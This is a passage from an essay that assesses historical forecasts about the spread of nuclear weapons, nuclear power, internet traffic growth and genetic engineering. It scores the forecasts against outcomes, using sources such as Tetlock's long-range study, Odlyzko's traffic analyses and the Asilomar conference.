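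Scholars also disagree about how hard governments tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Heisbourg, in *How bad would the further spread of nuclear weapons be*, argues that the international community never treated this as an overriding objective. Pelopidas points out that American presidents put other goals first when dealing with Israel and Pakistan.

Someone forecasting what will happen, and not just what would happen if nobody acted, has to forecast the response too. The American analysts of 1960 did this when they predicted that European countries would hold off on building nuclear weapons for as long as they trusted American protection, which was roughly right.

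### Experts looking 25 years ahead

The best evidence on long-range nuclear forecasts comes from a small study that began as a side project. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each person estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four people in the first group and eleven in the second counted as specialists because they had worked or published on nuclear weapons. The rest were well-educated generalists. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country.

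Between the forecasts and 2022, three countries went nuclear: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports a score of 0.97 for the specialists' 25-year forecasts and 0.89 for the generalists'. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones at every alarm threshold. It equals the chance that a random forecast about a country that went nuclear gave a higher probability than a random forecast about a country that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

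The average 25-year forecasts show where the specialists did better.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared and tested by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

At 25 years, the specialists had a Brier score of 0.05 and the generalists 0.08, where lower is better. Giving every country a 12% probability, the share of forecasts that came true, would have scored 0.10. The specialists' better score is impressive because nobody in 1988 could have known that share.

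Countries' nuclear status was predictable partly because it rarely changes. A forecaster who predicts no change for every country will usually be right, and one who also knows which few countries are close to changing will do very well. Countries take years to build a bomb, and the reasons for wanting one, such as the rivalry between India and Pakistan, can last for decades. In 1997 one forecaster reasoned that many states could build the bomb but were deterred by powerful forces, and worried mainly about South Asia and North Korea.

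But slow change doesn't explain all of it. Borders also change slowly, yet when the 1997 group forecast whether borders would move or regions secede, the specialists did no better than the generalists. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues, following a suggestion from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, think this is because countries acquire nuclear weapons in a few well-understood ways, while borders change for many local reasons.

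The specialists succeeded where Kennedy and Beaton had failed because they had far more history to work with. Healey had four cases and thought all of them supported the same conclusion, whereas by 1988 dozens of countries had considered the bomb and most had decided against it. The specialists also knew which governments still had active programmes.

The 0.97 also depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't show whether forecasters overestimated the total number of nuclear powers, as Kennedy did. Tetlock's forecasters also overestimated the total, though by much less than the forecasters of the 1960s. Their 25-year forecasts averaged about 18%, when 12% came true. For a list of 21 countries, that means expecting nearly four new declared nuclear powers when there were two or three.

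Only three countries in the study became nuclear powers, and one of them, India, had already tested a device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions on which forecasters had a realistic chance of doing well. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, because they had thought this more likely than the generalists had. If several of Iran's neighbours had then built their own bombs in response, much of that advantage would have disappeared.

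### Nuclear war and the luck problem

In December 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. He reasoned that if enough countries had enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some off. The arms race continued through the 1960s, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

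Snow was right that small risks add up, as they do in a building project. With an independent risk of *p* each year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in *T* years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. But Snow had no record from which to estimate the annual risk, and his claim of certainty within ten years implied a risk of about 26% a year, even if "certainty" meant only 95%. He also assumed that more weapons would simply increase the risk, although governments could respond with better safeguards and fear could make leaders more cautious.

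The 81 years without nuclear war since 1945 are strong evidence against a constant annual risk as high as 5%, but weak evidence that the risk is small. At 5% a year, the chance of going 81 years without nuclear war would be 0.95⁸¹, or about 1.6%. At 2% it would be 19%, and at 1% it would be 44%. The record is therefore consistent with an annual risk of 1%, which most people would find alarming. The risk has surely not been constant either, and a count of years without nuclear war doesn't distinguish the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 from a quiet period in the 1990s.

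Shorter records are even weaker evidence. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody can know whether the true risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5%, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years. Heisbourg similarly complains that the absence of nuclear use has made the past spread of weapons look more benign than it was.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked the 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

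| Period from 1997 | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' averages correspond to a fairly steady risk of 0.5% to 0.7% a year. The generalists' averages imply about 1.4% a year over the first decade but only 0.5% a year over the century, so they probably didn't allow enough for risk building up over time. The specialists have also scored better so far, because they gave nuclear war a lower probability and none has occurred. A single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed that ranking, so the scores are weak evidence that the specialists understood the danger better.

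The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum made a more accurate forecast than Snow. He predicted in 1983 that the nuclear future would resemble the past, with the superpowers keeping their weapons and continuing to deter each other. He has been right for over forty years, but by the same calculation, his forecast would also have had a fair chance of coming true if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year.

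### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". He gave no date, and people still argue about whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion. Either way, he was reasoning from the huge amount of energy in a small amount of fuel. That was a good guide to the power of a bomb but a poor one to the price of electricity, because even if the fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires.

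The commission's later projections were more sober in tone but also far too high. In the early 1970s it expected about a thousand reactors in the United States by 2000, but only about a hundred were running that year. Planners were used to demand for electricity growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade. At that rate, demand would have grown sixfold from 1973 to 2000, but it roughly doubled.

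Slower demand could therefore account for a threefold shortfall, and high costs probably explain much of the remaining factor of about three. American reactors begun in the late 1960s and the 1970s often cost two or three times the initial estimates, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century.

In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky included nuclear demand in 2000 among the forecasts they called "essentially unique." Electricity demand did take an unusual turn, and its extent would have been hard to foresee. The cost overruns were much less unusual, since other large construction projects were already running over budget. A forecaster who started from the record of those projects would at least have doubted that reactors would get steadily cheaper.

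### Digging with nuclear explosives

Some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals, mine ore and release natural gas from rock. The United States began Project Plowshare for this purpose in the late 1950s. In 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation still thought that such explosions "may have long-term economic importance", and Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of very likely innovations included mining with nuclear explosions.

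Supporters of nuclear excavation reasoned by analogy with the dynamite that miners and builders already used, arguing that a nuclear device could move far more earth for the same money. They were right about the physics. American engineers carried out 27 explosions for Project Plowshare, and one of them, in 1962, left a crater in Nevada nearly 400 metres wide. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred of its own, mostly to survey rock or help extract oil and gas, and used a few to seal burning gas wells.

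The analogy between nuclear explosives and dynamite failed because nuclear explosions leave radioactive debris, a difference that was already known. The 1963 test ban treaty banned explosions that spread such debris across borders, which was a serious obstacle to digging canals. Gas from the American test wells was slightly radioactive, and no company managed to sell it. The United States ended its programme in the 1970s and the Soviet Union stopped in 1988. Neither had dug the great canals that planners had imagined.

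The committee was more accurate about a side effect. It warned that promoting such projects would make nuclear explosives look desirable and acceptable to countries considering weapons. Nine years later, India's government called its first nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

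## How well did people forecast the internet?

While most forecasters overestimated how far nuclear technology would spread, forecasts of the internet were wrong in both directions, sometimes within weeks of each other. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and in June the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would soon "slow drastically". Traffic was roughly doubling every year, and kept doing so for about three more years.

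### An online community in 1968

The best early forecast came from J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who each ran computer research at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) during the 1960s and were in a position to make it come true. Their paper *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968) mentions that ARPA was already planning a network of 14 computers, so their forecast that such a network would exist was largely a statement of plans.

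Licklider and Taylor saw why the telephone, the obvious precedent for a computer network, was a poor one. Someone typing at a computer sends short bursts with long gaps between them, but telephone companies sold a continuous channel for at least a minute at a time. They described a small computer at each site that would hold messages for a moment and then forward them, so that many people could share a line. ARPA's network worked much like this when it opened in 1969.

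They put the cost of an hour online at about $16 per person, including $5 for processing and $3 for transmission. A day trip by air from Boston to Washington cost $64 in fares and took four hours of travel. Valuing those hours at $16 each brought the total to $128, which was also $16 for each of the eight working hours in Washington. The cost of processing had halved at least every two years for two decades, so three more halvings by 1974 would cut the $5 to about 63 cents. They concluded that the service would be affordable before many people were ready to use it.

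They worried more about the cost of transmission, which even satellites had not halved. If that cost stayed at $3, transmission would be nearly five times as expensive as processing by 1974. They suspected that the telephone companies faced too little competition.

In "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor made forecasts of what people would do online that look good now. They described communities based on shared interests instead of location, with tax advice, encyclopedias and event listings on demand. But they thought that working networks might reach critical size in six years if everyone joined in, and most of the public first heard of the internet in the 1990s. They also expected business trips to become rare and predicted, perhaps as a joke, that unemployment would disappear forever because debugging the network's software would keep the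 whole world busy.

The AT&T researcher Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that the network's planners did not consider e-mail a necessary feature, yet it was the main attraction for two decades.

### Three sceptics

By 1995 millions of people were online, and forecasters disagreed about how far the internet would spread and how much it would matter. The three best-known sceptics were wrong, but two of them knew the network very well, and their reasons are more interesting than the lines people quote.

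The astronomer Clifford Stoll had been online for two decades when *Newsweek* published his essay "The Internet? Bah!" in February 1995. Poynter (2015) calls the essay "breathtakingly off target", and it was wrong about shopping. Hasnain's *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana* quotes Stoll's argument that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

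Stoll's comparison of internet sales with a mall's was weaker evidence against online shopping than it sounded. If the internet's monthly sales equalled one mall's sales in an afternoon, they had to grow about sixtyfold to match that mall, which would take about six years if they doubled every year. Many companies also had good reason to work on secure payment. But Stoll was right that shops would not vanish quickly. According to Internet Scout, the Commerce Department found in 1999 that online sales had beaten the previous year's most optimistic projections but were still under 1% of retail sales.

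Stoll did better at predicting how people would behave online. In a passage that Gizmodo's *The Internet?* reprints, he compared the network to citizens band (CB) radio, a two-way radio popular with American drivers in the 1970s, whose users went by nicknames, harassed each other and made anonymous threats. Some internet users did behave this way, but CB radio was a fad, so it was a poor guide to how many people would go online.

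Stoll was also judging a network that was about to change. WJC (2018) notes in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that Stoll's 1995 book contains little about the World Wide Web. Stoll wrote in the book that he found faxing a handwritten note easier than sending an e-mail.

Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting computers, predicted in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" during 1996. He gave 11 reasons, according to Elon University's collection of early internet predictions. He argued that the network was already overloaded at times, and that because customers paid a flat rate, extra traffic brought in no money for extra capacity. He expected investors to notice in January how little they had earned, and he thought local telephone monopolies had no motive to offer faster connections. He also reasoned from broadcasting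 in a passage in the same collection, writing that advertisers spend heavily only on media with measured audiences and that most people who tried the internet would go back to watching television.

The internet did not collapse, and Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, describes eating the article that predicted it would in front of about 1,000 people at a conference. By then he had offered a much weaker definition of a collapse, in which more than 50,000 people lose access for more than an hour. *Metcalfes "imminent death of the internet" prediction* (England, 1996) preserves an exchange in which one correspondent objected that by this standard the internet had died whenever 100,000 people got no response from IBM's website.

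Several of Metcalfe's obstacles were real, but he treated things that could slow the network as things that would destroy it. Network engineers later told Odlyzko that shortages of equipment and lines were one reason traffic growth slowed so sharply in 1997. Even so, traffic still roughly doubled each year. Congestion tends to limit itself, because each person who gives up leaves more room for the others. Investors did lose a great deal of money, but not until 2000.

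Krugman's *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998) began with Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of likely innovations. By his count, only about a third had arrived, fewer than Albright's judges later counted. He concluded that technology had progressed less than people expected. He added that word processors had hardly improved since the late 1980s, and that information technology employed no more than 3 or 4% of American workers.

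Krugman took an outside view but chose his reference class badly. He noticed that the successes on the list were mainly in information processing, where Albright's judges put the success rate at about 80%, yet he used the whole list to argue that people were expecting too much of computers.

Krugman's other argument was about Metcalfe's law, which states that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. He objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other", so most of those connections are worthless. He therefore expected the internet's growth to slow, and its effect on the economy to look no greater than the fax machine's by 2005.

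Krugman had a point about the connections, but his argument treats the internet as a kind of telephone. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko) observed in the same year that much of the traffic came from popular websites. People can read a newspaper online without having anything to say to anyone. Krugman later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the coming productivity boom, according to Econlib (2014).

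### Doubling every hundred days

The Commerce Department took its growth figure from UUNET, a large network operator, and the AP reported it as a fact about the whole internet. In *off-topic*, a message to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's managers had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic.

Internet traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold a year. Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, rising roughly a hundredfold over the two years. Before and after that period, it roughly doubled each year.

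Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to check the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic grows by a factor of 16 a year, or about 17 million over six years. The long-distance core of the American internet carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so it would have carried about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Shared among 500 million users, that is 1.5 million bits a second for each of them, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

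The true growth rate was hard to establish because companies kept their traffic figures private. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic at the end of 1997 in two ways. First, about 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits a second, produced roughly 1,000 terabytes a month, and offices probably produced at least as much again, for a total of at least 2,000. Second, the public exchange points where networks met carried 1,200 terabytes a month, which they guessed was 30% of the total, implying 4,000. This twofold difference matters little for judging whether traffic was growing twofold or twelvefold a year.

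They then extrapolated. Long-distance voice calls took up about 40,000 terabytes a month, ten times as much as the internet, and were growing by 8% a year. If internet traffic kept doubling, it would catch up after *t* years, where

4,000 × 2ᵗ = 40,000 × 1.08ᵗ, so t = ln 10 / ln(2/1.08) ≈ 3.7.

This points to internet traffic overtaking voice traffic in the second half of 2001, close to their own forecast of about 2002. By the end of 2000, internet traffic had reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, compared with 53,000 for voice, so the forecast was roughly on course.

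Many engineers knew the 100-day figure was false. Veterans of the large networks told Odlyzko they had stopped believing it by the late 1990s but kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some because the story helped them win bigger budgets. Managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, unaware that their own company's researchers had estimated a doubling. When Odlyzko corrected them in 2000, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the correction meant the company was gaining market share instead of losing it.

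Annual doubling did not last either. *How fast is Internet traffic growing?* (2008) reported Odlyzko's estimate that traffic was growing 50 to 60% a year, but doubted it because it relied on public data. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025) that traffic since 2021 has grown by an average of 16% a year on fixed networks and 19% on mobile ones. The doubling trend predicted traffic very well for about four years, but if American traffic had kept doubling from 1997 to 2025, it would have reached more than a thousand times what the whole world now sends.

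### Too much fibre

Telecoms companies built networks for much faster growth in demand than actually occurred. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold, while better equipment let each fibre carry a hundred times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

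Anyone could have forecast that fourfold growth from the figures that Coffman and Odlyzko published in 1998.

| Network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 0.10 × 2⁴ = 1.60 |
| Private company lines | 45% | 40% | 0.45 × 1.4⁴ = 1.73 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 0.66 |
| **All** | **100%** | | **3.99** |

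Investors had the wrong rate for the internet, and they also applied it to the other 90% of the network.

Some forecasters believed that new capacity would create its own traffic, as a new motorway can. The Swiss academic network SWITCH tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States at the end of 1998. Odlyzko found that traffic grew slightly faster for a short time, then went back to growing by about 88% a year.

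The glut ruined investors, but customers benefited as companies competed to fill empty cables. According to the Richmond Fed, the price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell by almost 90% in two years, from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002. Licklider and Taylor had worried about this cost of transmission.

People still disagree about what became of the fibre. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* claims that the world's networks eventually used all of it. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) has the impression that much of it never carried traffic because better fibre came on the market, although companies ran some of the new fibre through the old empty conduits. He hoped someone would send him real data.

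### Prosperity and democracy

The boldest forecasts were about the internet's effects on everything else. In July 1997 *Wired* published "The Long Boom" by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, an imagined history of the world up to 2020. They thought new technology and open markets could eventually double the world economy every dozen years, which requires growth of about 6% a year. Actual growth has been closer to 3%. Schwartz and Leyden also listed ten things that might spoil the boom, including a new cold war between the United States and China, a rise in terrorism and a global plague. These warnings have proved more accurate than the main story, but they came without probabilities, and at least some of the ten dangers were likely to occur.

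Many people also expected the internet to favour democracy. In a passage of his 1995 essay that Wondermark's *True Stuff* reproduces, Stoll mocked visionaries who promised electronic town meetings and more democratic government, and replied that no computer network would change how government works. Both predictions were too simple, since protesters have used the internet to organise and governments have used it to watch and censor them. Nobody has a reliable way to work out how democratic the world would be without it. Radio would have been a useful precedent, because both Roosevelt and Hitler used it in the 1930s.

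### Would another precedent have done better?

Forecasters did best on cost and performance, where Licklider and Taylor had twenty years of prices to extrapolate. Predictions that the network would arrive were barely forecasts, because the people making them were funding it. On adoption, extrapolating measured traffic a few years ahead worked better than announcing that growth was about to stop or explode. Forecasts of economic and political consequences were the weakest and the hardest to score.

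Some of the bad forecasts relied on a poor choice of earlier technology, but none of the alternatives would have been right about everything.

| Earlier technology | Good guide to | Bad guide to |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | The appeal of e-mail | Traffic growth and pricing by the minute |
| Fax machine | Early use in offices | Effect on the economy |
| Library | Reference works at home | Quality control, since nobody edits most of the internet |
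| Broadcasting | Advertising and video | Who would produce the material |
| Highway | The need for costly construction | How quickly new capacity would fill |
| Railway | Overbuilding and bankruptcies | Perhaps how long the original lines would stay useful |

A well-read forecaster in 1995 could have used the history of the telephone to forecast e-mail, broadcasting to forecast video and the railways to forecast the crash, and ended up with a fair picture of the next thirty years. But these histories don't show which one to use for which question. Some people did make the comparison with railways, but PBS reported on it after the fibre companies had gone bust.

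Asking about causes would have ruled out some of the comparisons. A fax machine is useful only if somebody at the other end wants the document, which limits how much people use it. A forecaster in 1998 could have seen that a website has no such limit.

Forecasters could not have correctly estimated the internet's growth rate from any earlier network. Voice traffic was growing by about 10% a year and mobile calls by 30 to 40%, so only the internet's own record was a good guide to its growth of 100% a year.

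Older technologies were much more useful for predicting how quickly people would change their habits. Odlyzko found that new online products still took about a decade to become widespread, though the web itself was an exception. After the crash, the Dallas Fed (2002) recalled that investors in the 1990s had counted on internet television, music downloads and live video. All three arrived, but too late for many of the companies that had borrowed money to carry them. DE-CIX (2026) reported that the busiest day of 2025 at its internet exchanges was a Champions League matchday.

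## How well did people forecast genetic engineering?

The biologists who first worried about genetic engineering, in the early 1970s, had no past accidents or trends to base forecasts on, because nobody had yet made the organisms they feared. Internet forecasters, by contrast, could check their guesses against measured traffic.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. A biologist uses the same enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism and to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. The matching ends stick together, and a second enzyme seals the join. The biologist then puts the ring into a bacterium, usually the gut microbe *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium copies the new gene whenever it divides, and may also make the protein the gene encodes.

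### A pause and a conference

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) recounts that the natural next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, but Berg dropped the experiment after a colleague raised concerns. People worried that *E. coli*, which lives in the gut, might start to spread cancer. The next year Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms, so many laboratories could soon do the kind of experiment Berg had dropped.

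In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Every laboratory seems to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to resume.

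Scientists at the Asilomar conference decided to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking, while the highest required air locks, showers on the way out and bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. The scientists also wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

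The statement is hard to score as a forecast because it contains no probabilities. It does say that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect", and it recommends starting with strict rules and changing them as evidence comes in.

### Smallpox, rabbits and atoms

There was no clear reference class for the new organisms, as Grace observes, so people argued from whatever resembled them.

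One obvious comparison was with pathogens that had escaped from laboratories. In 1973 a laboratory assistant in London caught smallpox at work, and two people who caught it from her died. In 1977 a strain of flu almost identical to one from around 1950 spread across the world, probably after an accident in a laboratory or a vaccine trial. These cases were a good guide to whether engineered bacteria would escape, but not to what would happen afterwards, because smallpox and flu viruses were already very good at infecting people.

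Introduced species were another precedent. Rabbits overran Australia partly because few of their natural enemies lived there, and a microbe with no close relatives might spread similarly. But rabbits had evolved to live outdoors, whereas the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against engineered microbes, and scientists already knew that mutants tended to be feeble. A difference of this kind invalidates an analogy under Bartha's test, though in 1975 it was still partly a guess. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or harm them.

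Some critics compared the new biology with nuclear physics. In his 1978 memoir, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote that science had crossed a forbidden line with both the splitting of the atom and the chemistry of heredity. This moral argument didn't help anyone estimate the chance of an outbreak.

### Were the accidents improbable, or did the rules prevent them?

Scientists now widely agree that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. The danger may never have existed, or the precautions may have worked. If the precautions worked, the warnings helped prevent the harm they predicted, as some nuclear warnings may have done.

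Experiments can help separate the two. In 1975 British researchers had volunteers swallow K-12, and it disappeared from their guts within days. Later in the decade, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested something close to Berg's original worry. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not catch the virus, although polyoma itself infects mice easily. The experiment covered only one virus and one animal, but it was a fair test of the central fear, and the researchers had chosen conditions that favoured infection.

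The loosening of the rules was a larger, unplanned test of whether they had been preventing accidents. NIH made the Asilomar recommendations conditions of its grants in June 1976, relaxed them substantially from the start of 1979, and by the early 1980s had freed most routine experiments from special containment. If the strict rules had been preventing nine accidents in ten, the same amount of work under loose rules should have caused about ten times as many. Laboratories did vastly more of this work over the next four decades, and no recombinant organism is known to have caused an outbreak among the public.

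Grace also reports that one biological barrier, *E. coli* disabled so that it could not survive in the wild, was weaker than its makers believed. Grace suggests counting how often harmless engineered bacteria escaped in those years, but did not attempt it. The count would help settle why there was no harm, because frequent harmless escapes would show that safety depended mostly on the organisms themselves rather than on containment.

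The accidents were therefore almost certainly improbable for ordinary gene cloning. The record is much weaker evidence about the experiments that Berg and colleagues wanted to postpone, because laboratories never did those freely. Forty years of cloning insulin genes does not show that it is safe to add toxin genes to a dangerous microbe.

Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that the risk was low. The Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement, as did Stanley Cohen. People who put the risk very low were the better forecasters, but the cautious scientists didn't need to believe that disaster was likely to justify a pause. They paused some experiments for about seven months, which seems reasonable because no one had yet done the tests that would reassure everyone.

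The organisers of the Asilomar conference left deliberate misuse off the agenda, though one of the working groups warned about military applications. Within a few years, Soviet scientists were secretly engineering antibiotic resistance into germs meant for weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, so this danger may have been smaller than it sounds. But because the agenda excluded misuse, the conference's safety record doesn't show that the organisers were right to leave it out.

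### What the 2025 meeting made of the old forecasts

Scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar again in February 2025 but gave no collective verdict on the 1975 forecasts. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetically modified organisms, reports that they failed to produce a joint statement, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes "entreaties" that each participant could choose to sign.

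Some people did comment on the assumptions of 1975. Marken, who helped run one of the meeting's five themes, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking that came out of 1975 equated safety with physical containment. That makes no sense for a crop, or for bacteria that live in concrete and repair its cracks, because they are meant to be released. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended the first meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that fear of the dangers had prompted it, but that most people there were more excited about the research they would soon be doing.

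Marken's criticism is the more useful one for forecasters. Berg and colleagues had mentioned that large-scale uses in farming and medicine might cause serious problems in the longer term. But Baltimore recalled that people at the conference spent little time on dangers more than five years away, so they had planned for leaks from laboratories but barely for organisms that people would plant in fields.

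### Bacteria as factories, and crops

The early enthusiasts had one clear success in forecasting the benefits. Miller and Conko (2004), in *The Origins of "Biotechnology"*, recall predictions in 1970s headlines that bacteria would become miniature drug factories. American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, only nine years after Boyer described the method. By 1999 more than 50 other gene-based drugs were available.

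Genetically engineered insulin was developed quickly because doctors had been injecting insulin from pigs and cattle for sixty years. They already knew what it did and how much to give, so engineers only had to find a new way to make it. Forecasts were wrong much more often when a treatment also required researchers to understand a disease.

Genetically modified crops spread just as quickly in some places. American farmers began growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans commercially in 1996, and the beans covered 17% of the country's soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 94% by 2014. Farmers in most of Europe have planted hardly any modified crops, although they could have bought much the same seeds if their governments and customers had wanted them. The most ambitious crops, such as the cereals that scientists in the 1970s hoped would make their own nitrogen fertiliser, have still not arrived.

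Golden Rice, which researchers engineered to supply vitamin A and announced in 2000, shows how an analogy can mislead. Supporters compared it with the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through poor countries from the 1960s. Parayil (2003) objected that the Green Revolution was a public programme of technology transfer and aid, whereas a multinational company owned Golden Rice. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow the rice only in 2021, and a court stopped them in 2024. Parayil was right that the resemblance was shallow, but ownership was probably not the main obstacle. Breeders struggled to get good yields, regulators were slow, and campaigners fought the crop at every stage. These problems had held back the Green Revolution varieties less.

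### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene, often inside a modified virus. Doctors treated the first patient in an approved trial in 1990. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, recalled in Global Agenda (2003) that the method had raised hopes of quick solutions to a long list of illnesses. A young man died in an American trial in 1999, and by 2003 a child in a French trial had developed cancer because of the virus used to carry the gene.

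Collins still expected gene therapy to return and "play a significant role in the treatment of some diseases" once researchers developed safer ways to deliver genes. This was a good forecast, though leaving out a date made it easier to get right. The United States first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease, a rare form of blindness, in December 2017, 27 years after that first patient was treated.

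Gene editing, which changes DNA already in the cell, moved faster. Biologists showed in 2012 that they could program the CRISPR system to cut chosen DNA sequences. In late 2023 Britain and then the United States approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to make a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth, and put them back after chemotherapy. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor designed for his mutation.

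Eleven years from method to medicine is fast, but patients had waited more than sixty years since Vernon Ingram identified the fault in sickle-cell haemoglobin in the 1950s. Genome research also contributed to Casgevy, which turns down a gene whose role researchers discovered in 2007 and 2008 by comparing DNA across many people. Collins had said this kind of research would produce new treatments.

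### Collins's dated predictions

Unlike most enthusiasts, Collins attached years to his forecasts. In his published lecture *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), he imagined a 23-year-old smoker named John visiting a doctor in 2010. Fifteen genetic tests put John's risk of lung cancer at six times the average and his lifetime risk of heart disease at 70%. The doctor prescribes drugs that suit his genes and bring his heart risk down to normal. Shaken by the results, John quits smoking.

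The story assumed that one to three genes would largely determine a person's risk of each disease. Critics quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* say the underlying error was that Collins expected tight causal links between DNA and complex diseases. Researchers instead found that hundreds of variants contribute to many common diseases, mostly by tiny amounts. A doctor can do very little with the knowledge that a variant raises someone's risk from 10% to 11%.

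Collins gave a good reason for caution in the same lecture. Haemochromatosis, an iron disorder, looked like the ideal case for genetic testing because it was common and treatable, and one mutation caused most cases. Yet many people with the mutation never became ill, so he advised more research before anyone screened the population. If testing was not ready for the easiest disease, it was unlikely to be ready for heart disease in eleven years. Like the expert on Kahneman's curriculum team, Collins knew the relevant history but did not use it when he told a detailed story.

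He also kept a list of six shorter-term predictions for 2010. *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) reprints the list and reports that all six had come true, "with some caveats". It also describes the consequences for clinical medicine as "modest" so far and says that the genome project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Both judgments are fair, because some of the predictions were easy to meet. One was that many primary-care doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine, which a few courses and a handful of tests could satisfy.

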